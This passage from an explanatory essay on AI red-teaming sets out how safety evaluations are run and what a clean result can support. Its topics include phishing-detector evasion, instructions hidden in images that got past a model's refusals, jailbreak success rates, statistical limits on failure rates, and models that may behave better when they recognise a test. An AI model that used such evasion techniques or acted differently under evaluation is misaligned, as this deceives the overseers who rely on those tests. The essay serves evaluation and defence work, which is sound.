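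The attackers' methods are known for a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so keeping the query count low may have taken the winners extra time.

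Attackers with access to gradients can also use them to defeat phishing detectors. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on as many as 451,514 real phishing pages and inspected 6,000 failures by hand. Among these failures they found simple changes, such as writing Facebook's name in capitals. They then altered logos, using both visible changes and small calculated ones that required access to a model. Both kinds badly weakened the detectors that rely on logos. So although few gradient attacks are known, that doesn't mean they would fail.

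### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft's AI red team reports that it, too, prefers simple methods. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe more than 80 operations, covering over 100 products by October 2024. They write that "basic" techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. Gradient methods also usually need white-box access, which most commercial products don't give attackers.

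One red-teaming operation tested a model that accepts both images and text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the team put the instructions inside an image. The developers' safety training had apparently covered text much better than pictures of text. A gradient search over typed messages would have missed this failure because its search space didn't include images.

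The team also examines the software around the model. In another operation, they found that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg with a known kind of security flaw, which could have given an attacker access to internal systems. Searching for harmful replies would not have revealed it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues) likewise points out that researchers often study models in isolation, although companies use them as parts of larger systems.

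"Basic" here means technically simple, and such attacks can still use a lot of knowledge. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm a product could cause and work backwards to possible attacks. They also consider the model's abilities, and see little point in encoding instructions if a small model can't read encoded text. They use automated attacks such as PAIR and TAP as well as handwritten prompts.

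The claim about gradients summarizes experience, not a controlled comparison. The supporting examples include no success rates, budgets or gradient attacks on the same product. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite the phishing study as part of their evidence, so the two sources are not fully independent.

Simple attacks also go out of date. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attempts to disguise a request's wording succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in campaigns of 50,000 attempts. A single persuasive message succeeded 0.42% of the time on Claude Fable 5 but 7.63% on the next version, Fable 5.1. TAP, a much more resource-intensive search that adapts its messages to the model's replies, succeeded 5.02% of the time on Fable 5 and 8.75% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion was therefore almost as effective as TAP on Fable 5.1 but far less effective on Fable 5. A red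 team that chose its methods from Microsoft's experience up to 2024 would need to check that they still worked.

### Successes without a denominator

People publish case reports when they find something, so it is hard to compare methods by counting cases. Suppose red teams make 500 attempts with simple techniques, of which 10% succeed, and 50 attempts with gradient-based techniques, of which 20% succeed. If they publish every success, readers will see 50 simple attacks and 10 gradient-based ones. The simple techniques will look five times as productive, although each gradient-based attempt was twice as likely to succeed.

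This probably affects reports of real attacks even more, because outsiders seldom have gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about systems that detect network intrusions, which outsiders normally can't query either. Some attackers without gradients may use a cruder search instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a version of GCG, but suggests that a criminal could try random changes and keep the best. A company's own red team can use gradients or, as OpenAI did before GPT-Red attacked the vending-machine agent, build a simulation for practice.

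Once an attack works, such as cropping a logo, criminals also have little reason to look for another, so field records mostly contain the failures that take the least effort to exploit. The records help in deciding what to fix first, but they are a poor guide to which failures would remain after those fixes, when attackers might find a more thorough search worthwhile.

The Go result suffers less from this problem because a single reliable attack is enough to disprove its target, the idea that years of expert use will expose every serious weakness. The result can't show how often generic search beats expertise, since researchers whose trained attackers fail are less likely to publish. A few successful phishing pages also don't show how often domain knowledge is enough.

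Like the reports of bugs that AI models found in heavily fuzzed software, these reports don't count the failures that the successful method missed. Failures that both kinds of search missed go unrecorded until someone finds them. The gift attack was apparently one of these. When Tseng and colleagues discovered it, people had been using KataGo for more than four years, and earlier attacking programs had played many thousands of games against KataGo.

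## What can be claimed when a search finds nothing

A red team that finds nothing may have missed a flaw, just as years of play failed to reveal the gift attack on KataGo. The claims a developer can then make depend mainly on how the team chose its tests, and random sampling supports the clearest claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of all requests, and a team tests *n* requests drawn independently at random. All of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The team doesn't know *p*, but it can rule out values that would make a clean result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the largest value it can't rule out satisfies

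(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the limit is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a team runs *n* independent, representative tests and finds no failures, it can claim with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in ten million similar requests. To lower the limit to one expected failure in ten million requests, the team would need 30 million clean tests.

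The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than one in 20 tests of this size would find nothing. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how far a clean result should shift such beliefs. It compares a model with a given failure rate to one that fails half as often.

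| Clean tests needed | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a model with this rate to pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| To shift the odds tenfold towards the model that fails half as often | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |

A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. A model that fails on 1% of such requests would have about a 0.5% chance of getting through all 520 without a failure, but a model that fails on one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance.

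The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tried three definitions: harmful replies only, harmful replies and failures to refuse, or both of these and gibberish. The model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. The same replies could therefore lead to very different forecasts of failures after release, depending on the definition.

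### Repeated tests and new users

The rule of three applies to independent tests, but red teams often write many versions of the same prompt. If prompts come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, a common correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose a team writes 3,000 prompts from 120 templates, 25 from each, and ρ is 0.1. The divisor is 3.4, so the tests are equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. If every version of a template always gave the same result, the team would have only 120 independent tests and a limit of 2.5%. Trained attackers can make this problem worse by repeating a few strategies, as PIPETTE reports.

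When a tester writes 100 messages, each in response to the last reply, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* counts the whole campaign as one trial, not 100 independent tests. A second trial would need another tester, or a fresh start that uses nothing from the first.

The same paper shows how published figures can obscure the unit. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampled five replies to each, and reported four cases in which a reply was more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual replies, though, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

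One safe reply also doesn't show that a prompt is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it replied harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it replied harmfully at least once to 74%.

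Small changes in wording also mattered. Angell and colleagues estimated that the same model had a 1.3 in ten million chance of giving a harmful reply to one request about spreading prejudice. They then had another model reword the request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the estimated chance for the worst version was 28%. A team that tested only the original wording could have repeated it thousands of times without seeing a failure.

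The rule also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. Suppose one customer in 100,000 uses a phrase that makes the shop's chatbot issue a forbidden refund. The team tests 3,000 random conversations and probably finds nothing. Someone then posts the phrase on a forum, and one customer in 100 starts using it. The expected number of forbidden refunds in ten million conversations rises from 100 to 100,000, although the chatbot hasn't changed. The failure rate is now 1%, well above the 0.1% limit that was correct when the team ran its test.

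Prompts in public benchmarks differ from ordinary chatbot messages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a standard measure of similarity, benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other and 0.06 with the real messages. But the benchmarks were designed to imitate attacks, and this comparison doesn't show whether they resemble real ones. Measuring that would take a large public collection of real attacks, and the paper identifies none.

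### Estimating what a search hasn't seen

The rule of three uses only the fact that every test passed, but the tests also contain information about how varied the system's behaviour is. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to use this kind of information while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose the shop's team runs 3,000 random conversations and sorts them by what the chatbot did, such as tracking a parcel or quoting the refund policy. It finds 60 kinds of behaviour, 12 of which appeared only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind is

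kinds seen exactly once / number of tests = 12/3,000 = 0.4%.

This works because we can remove one conversation at random and treat it as the next test. It would look new only if no other conversation was of the same kind, which is true of exactly 12 of the 3,000.

If the team has seen no failures, a first failure would count as a new kind of behaviour, so its probability can't exceed the probability of seeing anything new. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses an estimate of the latter as an upper limit on risk after a campaign without errors, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* gives the same calculation.

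In the shop example, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1% from the same sample, which is lower than the Good–Turing figure. The Good–Turing figure is still useful because it shows that the chatbot does things the team hasn't seen yet. But it is only an estimate. It would be zero if no behaviour had appeared exactly once, and 3,000 tests can't justify an upper limit of zero.

Böhme's *STADS* (2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", applied these ideas to fuzzing. Inputs are like animals that an ecologist catches, and the paths they take through a program are like species. In one example, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on a program that decodes JPEG images. It generated 973 million inputs and found 5,392 paths but no crashes. A related formula estimates the total number of paths as

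paths found + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂),

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. This gave 5,408, so AFL had apparently found 99.7% of them. The estimated share was already 97.7% after one day, and a tester might reasonably have stopped then.

The estimate of 5,408 paths includes only those this fuzzer could eventually reach. *STADS* compares the problem to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh. If the fuzzer never generates files above a certain size, the estimate leaves out any path that needs a larger file. If a red team counts a chatbot's behaviours only in English, its estimate likewise leaves out failures that appear only in Welsh.

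### Searches that learn as they go

The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the search. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption because it builds on inputs that got further. In the four-byte marker example, each correct byte makes the whole marker easier to find, and this can't be predicted from the paths seen at the start.

In a real example from *STADS*, the method predicted after ten minutes on the JPEG program that AFL would have run 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark. AFL reached 83.3% because it had found a way into new code. Later predictions were much closer.

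*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that risk estimates designed for unguided fuzzing are far too low when the fuzzer adapts. To reach the estimated level of safety, a tester might have to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found the opposite error when the search doesn't adapt. One run of a program usually covers many pieces of code, and the standard method counts each piece separately. In their example, a first run that covers 23 pieces of code gives a "probability" of 23. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain something seen only once, which can't give a probability above 1. On eight real programs, the new estimate's typical error was a fifth as large, and testers who used the old estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much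 time.

A single conversation can show several new behaviours, so a red team should count conversations rather than behaviours. An attack that learns from the chatbot's replies, such as PAIR, becomes more likely to succeed over time, so a low estimate of risk based on its early attempts would be falsely reassuring. The team can avoid this by estimating risk from a separate random sample and using the adaptive attack only to look for failures.

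### Forecasting from near misses

A passed test may still have been a near miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used near misses to forecast failures that hadn't yet appeared. For each query, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that one randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest probabilities grew as they tested more queries.

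Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −log *Q*(*n*) often shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. A test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly find nothing. But the exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, one query in 10,000 will produce the behaviour at least 1% of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 10% of the time.

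The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values among 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

| | Trend in the highest values | Standard bell-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | About 50-fold | About 250-fold |
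| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The trend came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and its average error was 50-fold. This makes it useful for deciding whether to keep testing, but the error is far too large for a safety guarantee.

The experiments mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

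Forecasts can also help a team divide its budget between attackers. Jones and colleagues predicted whether a cheap attacking model or an expensive one would find the more dangerous query on the same budget. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. When the two results differed by more than a hundredfold, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

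All these forecasts assume that the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in users or attackers, and they never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead. Angell and colleagues later accurately forecast the worst risk among thousands of reworded requests using 30% of them. But they too split one collection at random, so the result doesn't show what happens when attackers try something new.

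### Probabilities too small to sample

Sometimes a team can estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

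Wu and Hilton tested four methods of estimating how often a particular token would be a tiny language model's top choice. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were random strings of tokens from eight sources, such as Python code or Spanish text. They ran about 4.3 billion samples per source to get the true answers, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

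Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produced the token, one of them with a technique adapted from GCG. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates. The other two methods didn't search for such inputs. The better of them split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined parts from different samples, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other was barely better than always giving the same number.

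Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, because its search had found no example. Wu and Hilton's measure of error can't handle zeros, so they adjusted each method's estimates using the true answers, which a real red team wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison with a measure that accepts zeros. Importance sampling again returned zero for many rare tokens, while the recombination method overestimated.

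The newer paper's method breaks one rare event into a series of less rare steps. If each of six steps has a 10% chance, the series has a one in a million chance, but each step is easy to sample. This method's estimates were generally closer to the truth than the recombination method's, but more scattered. When the measure penalized underestimates heavily, the recombination method often scored better because it tended to overestimate. A team checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer overestimates.

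More recent methods work on whole replies. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more likely, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes a failure more common by reversing the effect of a model's latest training, then estimates the original rate. Its main example used 4,096 replies, about 87 times fewer than measuring the rates directly. Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights and estimates the risk only for requests someone has already chosen, so it can't replace a search for requests nobody has thought of.

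### After a failed attack

If GCG uses up its query budget without success, the rule of three doesn't apply, because its queries aren't independent draws from any population of users or attackers. Each suffix is a small change to an earlier one, so the attack may have searched almost entirely within one small region of the search space. A failed gradient attack therefore supports no claim about how likely the system is to fail.

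If an attack fails in 30 independent restarts from random points, the team can say with 95% confidence that the attack works from fewer than about 10% of starting points. This result applies only to that attack, and a different one might still succeed immediately, as happened with several image defences whose designers had relied on generic attacks.

A failed search is better evidence if the team knows how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends trying it on a model known to have the fault. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the search reports a fault in such a model, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so in an acceptable one. A search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by

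(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀).

Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of faulty models (*q*₁) and 10% of safe ones (*q*₀). If it fails on a model, the odds that the model is faulty fall to a ninth of what they were. If *q*₀ were 85%, with *q*₁ unchanged, the odds would fall only to two thirds, because an attack that succeeds on almost every model does little to distinguish safe models from faulty ones.

Researchers can estimate *q*₁ by planting faults. AuditBench's agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. If natural faults were as easy to find and the agent never raised a false alarm, one run that found nothing would cut the odds of a fault by about a third. The cut would be smaller if the model recognised the test and behaved better than usual.

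### Certified robustness

A *certificate of robustness* is a proof that no input change in a declared set can alter the result, even one that nobody has tried.

Suppose a simple image classifier calculates a margin, the score for "dog" minus the score for "truck", as a weighted sum of pixel values between 0 and 1. If each value can change by at most ε, the margin can fall by at most

ε × (sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs).

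With ε = 8/255 and weights that add up to 40, the margin can fall by at most about 1.25, so a picture with a margin of 2 stays a "dog" under every permitted change. Verification programs extend this idea to deep networks by calculating upper and lower limits for each neuron, layer by layer. The limits usually get looser with each layer, so a program may fail to certify a picture that no attack could break.

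The proof applies only to the declared set. A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover the rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues used. Each certificate also covers only one original picture. If 1,000 randomly chosen pictures all receive certificates, up to 0.3% of similar pictures could still lack one, by the rule of three.

For text, it is hard to declare a set of inputs that is both useful and small enough to check. Suppose a user can replace up to two words of a 20-word message, each with one of five synonyms. That gives 4,851 versions, including the original. If the chatbot always gave the same reply to the same message, a team could check the whole set by testing each version once, but the result wouldn't cover an attacker who writes a different message.

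The shop can get a much broader guarantee by changing the software around the chatbot. If the refund function rejects any request without an employee's approval code, no message can make the chatbot issue a forbidden refund by itself. This guarantee depends on the function working correctly and the chatbot having no way to obtain a code, but both are easier to check than every possible conversation.

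### Neuron coverage

Coverage might seem a middle way between sampling and proof. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage*, which counts a network's neurons instead of code branches. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares it to measuring which statements of a program a test has run.

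High neuron coverage can be easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that unusual failures could still be found after coverage reached 100%. In *DeepXplore*, by contrast, all 10,000 MNIST test images covered only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. The activation threshold and the choice of network probably explain much of the difference, so the percentage means little by itself.

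Activating every neuron once also leaves most combinations untested. If a layer has 20 neurons, two inputs can activate them all, one activating the first ten and the other the rest. But the neurons have more than a million on-off combinations, and a failure may occur only with a particular one.

Later measures are more detailed. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts outputs outside the range seen in training. These measures are harder to satisfy, but the added detail helps only if it is related to failures. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness.

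Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested the idea more directly by adding higher neuron coverage to the goals of existing attacks. As coverage rose, the attacks found fewer failures, the inputs looked less natural, and the network's answers were concentrated in fewer classes. A team that made neuron coverage its goal could therefore end up with worse tests.

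Recent proposals for language models, such as the grid in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* and PIPETTE's dictionary, count attack strategies instead of neurons. Strategies are closer to what a tester wants to know, but neither measure shows what share of all possible strategies the search covered. A Good–Turing estimate could show how often further attacks would use a new strategy, if the team drew the attacks independently from a fixed source.

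### What a defensible report states

A search that finds nothing does not guarantee that a system is safe, as both the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of red-teaming and Feffer and colleagues' warning about unnamed harms imply. It can still support a useful claim if the team states exactly what it searched and how. The table gives an example for the shop's chatbot.

| Item | What the team reports |
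|---|---|
| Search space | English conversations of up to ten customer messages |
| Distribution | 3,000 opening messages and follow-ups drawn at random from last month's conversations, one run each |
| Oracle | A check of the order database for refunds that no employee approved; it flagged all 20 that the team issued by hand |
| Budget | 3,000 random conversations, plus 40 hours of work by two testers |
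| Adaptation | None in the random sample; the two testers read the refund policy and changed their attacks in response to the replies |
| Exclusions | Other languages, web pages that the chatbot reads, stolen staff accounts and later versions of the model |

If neither part of the exercise found a forbidden refund, the random sample supports an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of forbidden refunds in conversations like last month's. An oracle that caught all 20 deliberate refunds could still miss up to about 14% of forbidden refunds, and allowing for that would raise the limit to roughly 0.12%.

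The shop can separately claim that, in 40 hours of testing, two informed people found no way to get a refund. Nobody can turn this into a rate without knowing how often such testers find a fault that exists, which the shop could measure by planting a few faults in a copy of the chatbot.

Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to make such calculations. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* reviewed nine public documents about leading models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and tests. It found none that showed how far the tests depended on each other.
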